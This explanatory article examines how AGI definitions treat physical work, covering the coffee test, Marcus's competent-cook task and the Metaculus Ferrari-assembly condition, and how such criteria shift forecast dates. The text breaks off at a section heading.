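# Physical tasks in definitions of AGI, and how they change forecast dates

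## What a definition of AGI has to settle about physical work

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is artificial intelligence with roughly the breadth of human abilities, but researchers, companies and forecasters disagree about which abilities count. Some definitions require an AI that can handle physical objects, while others require only thinking, or only work that a person could do through a computer. The choice of definition affects forecast dates because AI has so far advanced faster at mental work than at manual work, and a system may meet one definition years before it meets another.

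Suppose an AI can do every desk job as well as a good professional, including keeping accounts, writing software, drafting contracts and managing staff by video call. When engineers connect it to a two-armed robot and tell it to load a dishwasher, it cannot grip a wet plate, and it breaks the glasses.

Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, compared nine well-known definitions of AGI and related ideas, and the imagined system meets some of them but not others. Shane Legg and Ben Goertzel, who made the term popular among computer scientists, meant a machine that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do. The system is AGI by that definition. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus proposed five tests of general intelligence, and the system fails one of them, which is to work as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, means systems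 that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work", so the answer depends on how much of that work is manual and whether manual work counts at all. The earliest known use of the term, by Mark Gubrud in 1997, also leaves the question open. He described systems that could take the place of human intelligence at almost every stage of industrial or military work that requires it. Work on an assembly line needs both human intelligence and human hands, and his wording does not separate the two.

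Current claims about AGI also depend on loose definitions. In September 2026 OpenAI said that AGI may have arrived, or become imminent, with its model Astra. Musser pointed out in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that AI had met some older definitions several years earlier but still lacked abilities that others treat as essential.

### Families of definition

Some definitions of AGI contain a physical requirement, a condition that a system can meet only by touching or moving things. Examples include Marcus's kitchen test and the coffee test, in which a machine has to make coffee in an unfamiliar house.

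Cognitive-only definitions count mental abilities and deliberately leave out movement and touch. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It divides these abilities into ten components, such as reasoning, working memory and visual processing, weights each at 10%, and requires a score of 100% for AGI. Such a definition can still be strict because, as *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes, the AI must match the adult on every component, so one with poor long-term memory falls short however much it knows.

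AI meets a remote-work definition when it can do the jobs a person could do entirely through a computer. This definition excludes much the same things as a cognitive-only definition, but it is based on jobs rather than mental abilities. The imagined system meets this definition by construction. Economic definitions, of which OpenAI's is the best known, are also based on work, but they do not restrict it to work at a computer, and many do not specify what share of manual labour an AI would have to take on.

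Researchers disagree about whether AGI must be able to perform physical tasks. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) criticizes Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, for defining AGI by "cognitive tasks". That wording seems to exclude physical tasks such as locomotion, so the paper concludes that the definition is not general. Morris and colleagues, who also work at Google DeepMind, argue that the ability to perform physical tasks makes a system more general but is not required for AGI.

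### Physical and cognitive tasks

A physical task requires touching or moving objects or people. Typing and using a mouse do not count, although a person does both by hand. Morris and colleagues define cognitive tasks as those that are not physical. This distinction works for proving a theorem or carrying a sofa, but many real jobs lie in between.

Surgery combines cognitive work, such as reading scans and planning the operation, with the physical work of cutting and stitching, so an AI could do much of a surgeon's thinking without being able to operate. Driving is physical because it moves a vehicle and the people in it, but it requires hardly any dexterity. The AI controls the car by setting a steering angle and a level of acceleration or braking, and most of the difficulty is in seeing the road and predicting what other road users will do. A self-driving car could therefore meet a definition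 that required "some physical task" without naming one.

Operating a robot from a distance is the most awkward case for definitions based on remote work. A person can do the job entirely through a computer, so a literal reading of such a definition includes it, even though the robot is doing a physical task such as lifting a box. A definition meant to have no physical requirements therefore has to exclude this kind of job explicitly.

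It also helps to separate physical work from work that people do in person. Erdil (2024), in *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, observes that teachers and pharmacists generally work on site, but their jobs do not require complex perception or movement. Car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons need much more dexterity, and Erdil expects their work to take longer to automate. A count of jobs that require someone's presence therefore overstates the number that require great dexterity.

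Careful taxonomies of the mind also do not cleanly separate cognitive from physical abilities. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) lists ten cognitive faculties. One is generation, the ability to produce outputs, which includes motor control of "a body or robotic actuators" as well as the ability to press keys and move a mouse. Burnell and colleagues do not cover touch in detail because its importance for intelligent behaviour remains unclear, though they think it could be very useful for cooking or manufacturing. Under this scheme the imagined system has a weakness in a cognitive faculty. It is uncertain how much this would lower its score, because they leave open how to combine separate tests into one score per faculty. Hendrycks and colleagues leave out motor skills and touch, but their speed component includes reaction time and the speed and accuracy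 of moving a pointer, which in a person partly measure control of the hand.

### The robot's software and its body

When a robot drops a plate, its program may have misjudged the grip, or its hand may be too crude to hold a plate at all. One way to find out which is to have a person operate the same robot remotely. If the person can load the dishwasher with it, the hardware is good enough and the software is lacking. If the person fails too, the trial shows little about the software.

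A definition of AGI can cover the software alone or the whole machine. Hendrycks and colleagues say they omit motor skills because they want to measure the mind and not the quality of its actuators or sensors. That is a good reason to ignore a weak motor or a blurry camera. But omitting motor skills also excludes the program that decides how hard to squeeze, and the reason applies less clearly there because the brain does that job in humans.

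Burnell and colleagues instead recommend testing an AI system as a whole, including its built-in tools, because developers often do not disclose the parts and the parts may be hard to separate. They accept the awkward result that a model's measured intelligence then depends on what engineers have built around it, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator. The effect could be large in robotics, where the same model might pass a test in an expensive robot body but fail it in a cheap one.

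### Being able to do a task and being deployed to do it

Morris and colleagues argue that a definition of AGI should depend only on what a system can do, because requiring deployment would bring in legal, social and ethical hurdles unrelated to ability. A robot that can clean hotel rooms in a trial has the ability, even if hotels don't buy it because it costs too much, the insurer objects or guests dislike it. On their account, a definition can require that a system be able to replace workers, but not that it has already done so. They think OpenAI's definition may implicitly require deployment, because an AI has to be in use before anyone gets economic value from it.

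The gap can last for decades. Narayanan (2026) notes in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* that factories took 40 years to replace steam power with electricity, and that the self-driving car company Waymo began testing on public roads more than 15 years ago. Physical work adds a further delay because somebody has to build, ship and maintain every robot, whereas a company can copy a program to as many computers as it needs.

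A definition also has to specify what counts as being able to do a physical task. A robot that folds a shirt once, for a camera, in a laboratory its makers set up has shown less than one that folds whatever comes out of the dryer in a stranger's house. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* raises a similar question about mental tests, because the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues does not state whether an AI has to act on its own initiative or only perform when prompted.

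### Moravec's paradox

Most people find a dishwasher easier than a contract, but computers have tended to show the opposite pattern, so the imagined system is less odd than it may seem. The roboticist Hans Moravec gave the classic statement of this pattern in *Mind Children* (1988), observing that a computer can fairly easily match an adult on an intelligence test or at checkers, whereas engineers struggle, or fail altogether, to make one see and move about as well as a one-year-old. Others have since called this Moravec's paradox. Erdil notes that computers could multiply ten-digit numbers in the 1950s but could not match people at marking out every cat in a photograph until the 2010s.

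Moravec's explanation was evolutionary. Natural selection has had hundreds of millions of years to improve how animals see and move, but abstract reasoning is recent and has been refined little. On this view, people find reasoning harder than walking because they are superb at walking and not very good at reasoning.

Erdil also compares the computation used to train brains and AI systems. The brain performs the equivalent of perhaps 10^14 to 10^16 operations per second, so "training" an adult brain over the first 30 years of life, or about 10^9 seconds, takes some 10^23 to 10^25 operations. Leading AI systems in 2024 already used about that much computation or more, along with far more data. Erdil infers that where people still did better, the brain must have better algorithms. Evolution had the best chance to produce these in skills that are both very old and very valuable for survival and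 reproduction, such as perception and movement. Communication is old too, but being good at it brings little advantage when the rest of the species is bad at it. Erdil suggests that the pattern surprises people because they judge difficulty by how widely human performance varies, and nearly everyone can do things like pick up a cup.

Narayanan objects that nobody has tested Moravec's paradox. A proper test would take a sample of all tasks and compare how hard each is for people and for machines. Many tasks are easy for both, such as tic-tac-toe, or hard for both, such as predicting stock prices, but AI researchers find these uninteresting and rarely discuss them. That leaves the tasks on which people and machines differ, which naturally look like a paradox. Narayanan also points to computer vision, once a standard example of a skill that machines found hard. Object recognition improved sharply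 around 2012 and 2013, using ideas that scientists had largely worked out before Moravec's book appeared.

The objection is strong against the paradox as a general law, but weaker against the narrower observation that robots have lagged behind programs that reason, which Morris and colleagues also made in 2023. The vision example shows that a skill can stay hard for decades and then be solved within a couple of years. Past difficulty is therefore weak evidence about how long the robotics lag will last, where the lag is the time between AI meeting a definition's cognitive conditions and meeting its physical ones. Moravec misjudged the timing too. In the preface to a later book, he reported that his near-term projections from 1988 had held up pretty well, with one big exception: there were still no mobile robots to help around the house (Moravec 1998, *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Preface*).

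### How a definition becomes a forecasting question

Much of the evidence about when AGI will arrive comes from forecasting platforms. Metaculus, one of the largest, publishes questions about future events, collects probabilities from its users and scores them once the answer is known. "When will AGI arrive?" would be a poor question there because two careful readers could disagree about whether it had arrived. The question's author therefore has to write resolution criteria, the conditions that determine when and how the question is settled.

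Metaculus compares these criteria to a legal contract, and its administrators resolve the question by them rather than by the background text on the page. The administrators can annul the question if the criteria turn out to be defective, or resolve it as ambiguous if what happened is too unclear to judge. In either case, nobody receives a score.

The platform's main AGI question asks when a developer will devise, test and publicly announce the first general AI system. The site Manifold reproduces the criteria in *When will the first general AI system be devised*. They define an AI system as "a single unified software system" that must pass several tests, including a two-hour conversation in which human judges try to detect the machine and a task in which a robot assembles a model car. A forecaster who reads only the title may give a date for capable software without accounting for the robot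 task.

For a question about a date, each forecaster spreads probability over a range of possible dates. Metaculus combines these forecasts into a community prediction, based on their median and giving more weight to recent ones, and shows three points on the result. On the lower quartile, the forecasters as a group give a 25% chance that the event has happened by then. The median marks a 50% chance and the upper quartile 75%. On 26 October 2026 Metaculus showed these figures for two of its questions, the second of which concerns a "weakly general" system and has easier criteria:

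| Question | Lower quartile (25%) | Median (50%) | Upper quartile (75%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First general AI system | 26 March 2028 | 8 November 2030 | October 2036 |
| First weakly general AI system | 23 September 2026 | 3 September 2027 | 1 November 2029 |

The November 2030 date in the first row is a median, meaning that forecasters think general AI is as likely to arrive before then as to arrive later or never. They put half of the probability between March 2028 and October 2036, and a quarter after that. The range is lopsided, with less than three years from the lower quartile to the median and almost six from the median to the upper quartile. This is common in questions about technology, since an event can be delayed for a very long time but cannot come before now. Some probability may lie beyond the end of the scale. An early 2025 copy of Metaculus' *When will the first general AI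 system be devised* (2020) put 1.7% after December 2199.

The lower quartile date in the second row had already passed when the page showed it. This can happen without an error because forecasters predict when a system meets the criteria, and the administrators may only establish later that it did. Forecasters could therefore assign some probability to dates in the recent past.

By early December 2026, the Metaculus median for the first general AI system had moved to 15 April 2030, almost seven months earlier than the late-October median. In October, the medians for the two questions were a little over three years apart, but that gap reflects every difference between their criteria, so it measures the effect of the robot requirement alone only if the questions are otherwise the same.

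## The coffee test and other household tests

The coffee test, the best-known physical test for AGI, began as a remark in an interview. In July 2007, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak told a Brazilian technology magazine that intelligent machines were coming, but very slowly. He expected each robot to be good at a single task, and predicted that "we never will see a robot that makes a cup of coffee". Charcoal Design's *An Unachievable Goal?* (2007), a blog post published a few days later, quotes his reasons. A robot would have to walk to a house, open the door properly, take a wrong turn and come back, find the kitchen and work out which object might be a coffee machine. Wozniak thought a person spends 10 or 20 years learning all this. He also believed nobody could program it, so a machine would have to learn by watching people make coffee.

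The blogger replied that people spend most of those years learning to walk and navigate, after which they can learn to make coffee from a single demonstration, and that engineers could program the basic skills directly into a robot, as they had programmed Deep Blue to play chess. Wozniak later warmed to the idea. Computerworld reported that he wanted to design the coffee-making robot, and Assembly Magazine reported that he challenged inventors to build one that could brew a perfect cup in his house.

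### The written protocol

In October 2009, Ben Goertzel and the engineer Itamar Arel gathered researchers at the University of Tennessee to plan a roadmap towards human-level AGI. According to Foresight Institute's *AGI Roadmap meeting*, a participant's account, the group wanted tasks that a general intelligence could do but a hand-coded, narrow program could not. The classic candidate was the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation. Critics thought it was too hard and tested the wrong thing, since the machine has to fool a judge as well as show intelligence. The participant, probably the AI researcher J. Storrs Hall, proposed the "Wozniak Test", based on Wozniak's prediction.

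*Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, *AI Magazine*, 2012) reproduces the protocol almost unchanged. The robot starts at the door of a typical house or apartment. The householder has agreed to the test but has no connection with the robot's makers and no special knowledge of AI or robotics. The robot may ask questions, and will sometimes have to, but nobody may help it physically.

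| Stage | What the robot has to do | Abilities it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Door | Find a bell or knocker, or knock; notice if it has come to the wrong house or nobody is home | Vision, reaching, social judgement |
| Householder | Explain why it is there and wait for an invitation to enter | Speech recognition, conversation |
| Kitchen | Follow directions and gestures without hitting people, furniture or pets | Navigation, understanding gestures |
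| Supplies | Find coffee and equipment in someone else's cupboards, and cope if parts are missing | Object recognition, questioning, physical reasoning |
| Coffee | Work an unfamiliar machine, pour from a strange pot into a strange cup, and suit the householder's taste | Planning, dexterity, learning |
| Serving | Take the cup to another room | Navigation, steady carrying |

To cope with missing parts, a robot needs real understanding of how things work. For example, Adams and colleagues note that it can use a drip pot without its top, but not a percolator. They regard the combination of skills as the main advance, because researchers normally define a robot's problem beforehand, whereas in this test the robot "has to find the problems as well as to solve them".

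Much of the coffee test is mental work. In *Can Claude teach me to make coffee*, a blogger who writes as philh tested that part alone by acting as the robot's body. Philh sent photographs of a London flat to Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 and carried out its instructions. The model mistook a blue Thermos mug for a French press and cocoa powder for instant coffee. It never had Philh show it the counter where the kettle stood, so it settled for heating water in a saucepan. Philh got coffee only after helping the model several times. One commenter counted three mistakes that would have ended an unaided attempt, in a job that takes an experienced person about seven minutes.

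Other readers repeated the exercise at home with different models. Google's Gemini 3 Pro made no real mistakes, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 took six minutes and made one plausible slip. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 failed badly in another reader's kitchen. The reader followed Claude's instruction to press a button that was not the power button, and then got advice to report the espresso machine as broken. These were single trials in different homes, with forgiving humans carrying out the instructions, so they are not a basis for ranking the models. But they suggest that some general-purpose models could already handle the mental part of the test in an easy kitchen.

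### Whether a robot could cheat

Adams and colleagues think the test would be extremely difficult to cheat. A designer could give the robot a database of every coffeemaker on the market, but could not program the hand movements for every worktop, jar and scoop. According to the Foresight account, building a coffeemaker into the robot would be a much cheaper way to get coffee, so the only economical reason to solve the harder problem is to create a machine that can learn household chores in general.

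This argument is weaker now that the test is famous, because passing it would bring publicity. A company could record coffee-making in thousands of homes, train a robot only on those recordings, and pass with a machine that could not do other simple kitchen tasks. The protocol does not prevent this, but an examiner easily could by asking for tea instead, without warning.

The test also sets a fairly low standard of skill. Adams and colleagues say that most ten-year-olds can make coffee reliably with a little experience, and that a week's practice in various homes would prepare a child for the vast majority of kitchens.

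### Its place in the roadmap

The coffee test was one of seven scenarios in the roadmap paper. Others involved learning unfamiliar video games, working through a school reading curriculum and attending a high school as a virtual student. Adams and colleagues arranged them as milestones on a map of human mental development, with Jean Piaget's stages of individual development on one axis and Lev Vygotsky's stages of social learning on the other. The far corner of the map was human-level AGI as the computer scientist Nils Nilsson defined it, a machine able to do most paid human jobs. Adams and colleagues described coffee-making as a special case of Nilsson's broader test.

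The 2009 account calls the coffee test a *pons asinorum* for "embodied AGI". The phrase means "bridge of asses" and traditionally refers to an early theorem in Euclid that weak students could not get past. By that description, the test is an early step, and a robot could pass it and still be far from embodied AGI. The 2012 paper calls it a "Turing test equivalent for embodied AGI", which makes passing sound much more like proof that a robot has achieved it.

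Both versions restrict the claim to AGI with a body. The paper defines its final goal as human-level performance across "cognitive and intellectual abilities", and in some scenarios it lets researchers replace fine motor control with a simplified program or a human stand-in. Requiring every AGI to be able to make coffee therefore goes further than the paper did. Adams and colleagues also did not want any single task to decide whether a system counts as AGI. They recommended a few dozen related tasks, each fairly broad, and doubted that a competition could ever cover the whole roadmap.

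### Marcus's competent cook

Gary Marcus made the kitchen test harder in May 2022, after Elon Musk said that he expected AGI by 2029. In *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*, Marcus offered him a $100,000 bet and listed five things that he said AI would still be unable to do in 2029: follow the plot and characters of a film, do the same for a novel, work as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen, reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description, and translate mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check. Marcus had developed the list with the computer scientist Ernest Davis and described the cooking task as an extension of Wozniak's benchmark. Wadhwa and Marcus (2022), in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you’re wrong*, reported that other experts had raised the stake to $500,000 but that Musk had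 not replied.

Cooking a meal is much harder than making coffee. A cook has to cut ingredients of varying shape and firmness, judge when food is done, and do several things at once, and a small early error can ruin the meal. Marcus also argued in the letter that a general household robot needs far more intelligence than a self-driving car, because every home is different and has its own safety risks, while roads are much alike from town to town.

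Yet an AI can meet the terms of the bet without cooking. Marcus required only three of the five tasks, and in June 2024 he clarified that a single system must do all three. A program that understood films and novels and wrote reliable code would count as AGI under this rule even if it had no body.

A reader commenting on Marcus's newsletter objected that AI might fail the cooking task only because AGI had arrived before anyone built a robot dexterous enough to do it. The three-of-five rule partly addresses this objection, because poor hardware alone cannot make an AI fail overall. An AI without a suitable body is still at a disadvantage, since it must pass three of the other four tasks.

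### Three kitchens and twenty dishes

"Competent cook" is too vague for a forecasting question. Matthew Barnett wrote a precise version for Metaculus, and Manifold's copy of the question reproduces the criteria. The question requires a public and credible demonstration, by the end of 2029, of a robot that can cook in at least three kitchens it did not see during training. The robot must prepare at least twenty non-trivial dishes from an ordinary cookbook, with a failure rate no higher than 1%. Each dish needs at least three ingredients and some preparation beyond putting them on a plate and microwaving them. A failure is anything that stops the robot from producing the intended dish in an edible and recognizable form.

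Other conditions are less strict. The robot has up to a week to learn where things are in the kitchen and how to use them, much as a new employee would. It can take up to 130% of a professional cook's average time, so it has 78 minutes to make a stew that takes a professional 60.

In July 2025 the community prediction in Metaculus' *Will an AI be able to work as a competent cook* was 26%, almost unchanged from 27% in October 2024. The mean forecast was higher, at 33.5%, which suggests that a minority of the 302 forecasters thought success much more likely than the rest did. A Metaculus page from December 2024 gives a range of 12% to 54%. All these figures are well over a year old, which is a long time in robotics, so they are better evidence of how demanding forecasters found the criteria than of the odds at the end of 2026.

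### Single demonstrations and reliability

Much of the difficulty lies in the permitted failure rate. Suppose that a robot succeeds with 90% of the dishes it attempts, and that each attempt is independent of the others. It will probably pass a test that requires one successful dish, and if it may try twice, its chance of at least one success is 99%. Its chance of completing twenty dishes in a row is much lower:

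0.9^20 ≈ 0.12

A robot that is 90% reliable on each task has a 90% chance of passing one test but a 12% chance of passing the other, which requires twenty dishes without a failure. The chance of completing all twenty rises to 36% at 95% reliability per dish and 82% at 99%. The question could also be read as requiring twenty dishes in each of the three kitchens. A robot would then complete all sixty about once in 550 attempts at 90% reliability per dish, and only 55% of the time at 99%.

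Real failures are not independent. A robot that cannot work an induction hob will fail every hot dish in a kitchen that has one, and perhaps none in the next kitchen. This clustering makes a perfect run more likely than the formula gives for the same average success rate, because the failures are concentrated in a few kitchens.

A single filmed success is also weak evidence because the makers can choose what to show. A robot that succeeds only 10% of the time has an 88% chance of at least one success in twenty attempts, and viewers who see only that success cannot tell it from a robot that nearly always works. A perfect run of twenty dishes is harder to get this way, but a robot that succeeds on 90% of dishes would still manage it in about one of every eight runs, so judges need to know about every attempt.

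Twenty perfect dishes would not establish a failure rate of 1%, because a robot that fails 5% of the time would produce such a run more than a third of the time. The robot would have to cook about 300 dishes without spoiling any to rule out a failure rate above 1% with the usual 95% confidence. The Metaculus criteria do not require a trial of that size, and the administrators judge the result, so an impressive demonstration might count even though it could not prove the stated rate.

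Reliability also matters within each dish. If a recipe has ten steps and the robot performs each correctly 99% of the time, it completes the recipe about 90% of the time. A robot that looks almost perfect at picking up, pouring and stirring may therefore still fail about one recipe in ten, like the 90% robot in the example.

### The coffee-test markets

Manifold, where users bet play money on the answers to questions, has several markets on the coffee test. In the market on whether a robot will pass before 2029, the robot must enter an unfamiliar home, find the kitchen, identify and use the equipment, and make a properly prepared cup of coffee within 20 minutes. It must cope with obstacles, different lighting and different coffeemakers. But the criteria leave out most of the social steps in the roadmap protocol. The robot does not have to explain itself at the door, ask how the householder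 likes the coffee or serve it in another room.

The markets require one documented success and set no limit on failures. *The robot coffee test* (Gunz, 2026) describes a stricter version, in which a robot must make coffee in three unfamiliar places without any mistakes. A robot that succeeds 90% of the time in each place would pass this version 73% of the time, assuming the results are independent.

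| Test | Homes | Task | Reliability | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roadmap protocol | A typical home | Coffee to the householder's taste | No rate given | No limit given |
| Manifold coffee markets | An unfamiliar home | Coffee | One documented success | 20 minutes |
| Version quoted by Gunz | Three | Coffee | No mistakes | No limit given |
| Metaculus cook question | Three | At least twenty dishes | At most 1% failures | 130% of a professional's time |

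Traders generally give the more demanding tests lower probabilities, as one would expect. In May 2026 they put the chance of a documented coffee test before 2029 at 73%. An otherwise similar Manifold market with a deadline one year later stood at 80% in April 2025, while Manifold's copy of the cook question, with that same later deadline, stood at 24% in September 2025. Changing the task and the required reliability therefore lowered the probability by 56 percentage points. Gunz, of the investment firm Heptagon Capital, cites a median expert forecast of 2034 for the three-home version but does not name the survey, so that date deserves little weight.

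The Manifold figures are rough too, because only about a dozen people had traded in each of the two markets with the 2030 deadline. They are also somewhat inconsistent. In Manifold's *In what year will a robot be created*, traders in July 2025 gave a combined 71% to the years up to and including 2030, which is less than the 80% in the April market, even though the July figure covers an extra year.

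The markets require a public report on the machine's design and performance, as well as coverage in a scientific journal or relevant media outlet. This adds a difficulty unrelated to robotics. A parody market on Manifold used the same criteria for whether a human would pass before 2040, and it stood at only 76%. People often make coffee in strangers' kitchens, but hardly anyone writes a report about it. A robot could likewise have the ability for some time before it met the criteria.

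### The physical Turing test

Jim Fan, who leads robotics research at the chip company Nvidia, has proposed a household test that compares robots with people instead of setting a fixed failure rate. A robot passes when "you cannot tell whether a human or a robot did the task", as quoted in humanoid.guide's *Jim Fan in Three Minutes* (2026). In his example, given in Radical Ventures' *Radical Talks, Masterclass Edition*, someone throws a large party, leaves for work with the house in a mess, and comes home to find it clean and dinner ready.

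Because the test compares the robot with people, it allows for ordinary mistakes, such as occasionally breaking a glass. The test covers a far wider range of work than making coffee, and nobody has to watch the robot. But Fan's description leaves open how many houses the robot must clean, how long it may take and how closely the owner inspects the result. A slow robot might pass if the owner was out for ten hours but fail if the owner came home for lunch. Fan presents the test as an ambition for robotics, and a forecaster would have to settle these details before using it to date AGI.

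### A bet without a kitchen

Marcus kept household tasks on his lists for some time. In *Superhuman AGI is not nigh*, he named eleven things ordinary people do that he doubted AI could do by the end of 2025. Seven were physical, including making coffee or breakfast in random kitchens, cleaning unfamiliar homes, looking after children and riding a mountain bike along forest trails.

None of these physical tasks appears in the bet Marcus made in December 2024 with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* lists ten tasks and gives the terms of the bet. If AI can do eight of them by the end of 2027, Brundage wins and Marcus donates $2,000 to charity. Otherwise, Brundage donates $20,000. The list includes four of the five tasks in the letter to Musk, leaving out only the cooking task. It also includes all the non-physical tasks from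 the later list, such as writing legal briefs without invented cases and making Nobel-calibre discoveries.

Marcus and Brundage said they did not want the bet to depend on unpredictable advances in hardware, or on robotics, which Brundage had followed less closely. These practical reasons do not imply that cooking is irrelevant to general intelligence. But they agreed that success on eight of the ten tasks would be strong evidence of generality, so Marcus was willing to accept such evidence from a system that had never cooked.

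Removing the kitchen task made the deadline a forecast about software alone. If Brundage wins at the end of 2027, the result will not show when a robot could pass the coffee test. The test is no easier overall, because it includes writing a book worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, which few people could do, whereas millions can cook dinner in someone else's house.

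## The robotic assembly condition in forecasting questions

Marcus and Brundage left robots out of their bet, but Metaculus' main AGI question still includes a robot. Matthew Barnett, who also wrote the competent-cook question, opened it in August 2020. Its physical task is to build a large model of a Formula One Ferrari from a kit. Benjamin Todd, co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, notes in its article *Shrinking AGI timelines* that two groups with strong forecasting records used the question's definition of AGI: the superforecasters in a 2022 survey and the Samotsvety team in 2023.

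### Four conditions for one system

Metaculus requires a single software system to meet four conditions:

| Condition | Threshold |
|---|---|
| Conversation | Pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test that allows text, images and audio |
| Assembly | Build a 1:8 scale Ferrari 312 T4 model, or the equivalent, from human-readable instructions |
| Knowledge | Average at least 90% on the question set by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, known as MMLU |
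| Programming | Solve at least 90.0% of the interview-level problems in the APPS benchmark at the first attempt |

The Turing test is adversarial because the organizers tell the judges to ask difficult questions that favour the human participants. One successful test is enough if Metaculus' administrators think it was well designed. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, from law to abstract algebra. APPS has three levels of programming problem, and the interview level is the middle one. The system may submit only one program for each problem, which has to pass every test case.

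The knowledge condition used to be stricter. The criteria quoted in Alvin Ånestrand's *Forecasting AGI* (2025) required a system to score at least 75% in every subject, as well as 90% on average. By March 2026, Metaculus required only the 90% average, so a system that scored 92% in 56 subjects and zero in the 57th would pass with an average of 90.4%.

The system must also be "unified", meaning integrated enough that it can, for example, explain its reasoning on an exam question, or report its progress and identify objects while it builds the car. A developer therefore cannot enter a chatbot, a coding program and an unrelated assembly robot under one name. The rule is harder to apply to robots that use a large model to read instructions and plan, and a smaller, faster model to move the arms. If the large model can explain what the arms are doing, the pair fits Metaculus' examples, but a critic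 could still call the smaller model a specialized sub-system.

The same problem arises without robots. In September 2026 OpenAI proposed a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that an internal model produced the proof, while the released model, GPT-6 Astra, formalized and verified it. The proof is therefore evidence of what OpenAI's models can do together, but not of what Astra can do alone.

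### What the kit involves

The Ferrari is a partwork, a model sold in instalments. Scalemates' *Ferrari 312 T4 F1 1979* dates the original DeAgostini kit to 2014 and lists later versions from Centauria and Agora Models. Tom Spiro, a buyer, writes in *Deaugostini ( Centauria ) Ferrari 312T4* (2021) that the parts are plastic and metal and that some need glue.

*Ferrari 312 T4 Pack 01*, the first instalment of Agora Models' manual, has the builder lay out a shallow bowl, a soft cloth, tweezers, small scissors and cotton buds, then clean the front spoiler and apply decals of the sponsors' logos. The engine, in *Ferrari 312 T4 Pack 02*, is more delicate. The builder fits six air trumpets in numbered order without pressing on a mesh that could deform, and the couplings are so precise that some holes may need adjusting. The suspension, in *Ferrari 312 T4 Pack 06*, takes several types of screw,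 and the builder has to line up the holes in two parts before fastening them.

Assembling the model car takes more than 100 stages. By stage 103, in Agora Models' *Ferrari 312 T4 Pack 12*, the car already has a standard rear wing, which the builder can replace with the version Ferrari used in practice at Monaco and Long Beach. One step refers to a slot highlighted in a photograph, so a robot has to match the photograph to the part in front of it. In another step, the robot has to leave out the glue because the fit is temporary.

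Even a low error rate produces many errors over a long build. Suppose that the car takes 500 separate operations, such as placing a part or driving a screw, and that errors are independent. A robot that performs each operation correctly 99% of the time would finish fewer than 1% of its builds without an error. At 99.9%, it would finish 61% without one. But the criteria do not require an error-free build. A robot can pick up a dropped screw and try again, though a torn decal or a part glued in the wrong place may be impossible to fix. Noticing and correcting mistakes may therefore matter more than getting each operation right the first time.

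### The wording of the condition

The criteria require "general robotic capabilities, of the type able to" assemble the car. This could mean that the car is only an example, so a machine that can build nothing else fails, or that building the car is enough to establish the general ability. The sentence about demonstrations favours the second reading, because it requires only one demonstration and no second object.

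The robot must work "autonomously", which clearly rules out a person steering its arms. It is less clear whether a human helper may open the packaging, hand over the next bag of parts or pick up a screw from the floor.

Actuators are the motors, joints and grippers that move a robot. The phrase "when equipped with appropriate actuators" means that the test assumes suitable hardware and measures how well the AI controls it. The robot does not have to look human, so a developer could use a workbench with four arms, each holding a different tool. As with the dishwasher robot, a person could show that the hardware is good enough by using it to do the job by remote control.

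Even with this phrase, the condition depends partly on hardware, because someone must have suitable robotic arms before an AI can demonstrate assembly. A developer could also make the task easier with special equipment. A clamp shaped for each part would spare the AI from finding a good grip, and with enough such clamps the workbench would become an ordinary production line, which needs little intelligence. The criteria set no limit on this, so the judges would have to decide how much special equipment to allow.

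"Human-readable instructions" means the robot works from something like the printed manual, without engineers translating it into coordinates. Under the criteria, the developer could still train the AI on the same kit beforehand, or have it practise the build thousands of times in simulation.

The result has to be "satisfactory", but Metaculus doesn't define the standard. The optional wing and the optional engine weathering described in the manual are presumably unnecessary. A crooked decal might be acceptable, but a wheel that falls off probably would not be. The criteria also set no time limit, so a robot that took a month could still qualify.

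The words "or the equivalent of" keep the question usable if the kit goes out of production. They also leave the most room for disagreement, because the Ferrari kit combines small screws, flexible parts, glue, decals and a long sequence of steps, and other assembly tasks may match it in only some of these ways. A flat-pack wardrobe has screws and a manual but needs much less precision. A large Lego set has more pieces, but they are rigid and click together.

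### A convincing demonstration

An uncontroversial demonstration would begin with an unopened kit and the printed manual. The AI would find the parts, follow the pictures and finish the car without anyone touching the parts or steering the arms. An uncut film would show the whole build. An observer would occasionally ask the robot what it was holding and what came next, to check that the system was unified. The same system would also have to meet the other three conditions.

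Real demonstrations will probably be less clear-cut. A company might film only the difficult stages, use a different kit or leave its failed attempts unreported. The criteria would not necessarily exclude any of these, since they accept "a sufficiently similar demonstration" and set no success rate. Barnett's cook question is much stricter, allowing at most 1% of dishes to fail.

A Manifold market on Lego is more precise on several of these points. A humanoid robot must unbox a previously unreleased set of at least 5,000 pieces, read the manual and build the model in one continuous attempt, without remote control or programming specific to that set. Because the set must be new, the robot can't practice on the same model beforehand. The Ferrari condition allows such practice, which is its largest gap. But requiring a humanoid body makes the market partly a forecast about hardware, which Barnett's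 wording avoids.

A newer question, Metaculus' *When will commercially available robots be able to build a personal computer*, uses an object that many people assemble at home. Forecasters there say that the need for millimetre-scale work with several components at once could delay success, while standardized components could bring it sooner. Because the robots must be on sale, the answer also depends on when a company decides to market them.

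### How the question can resolve

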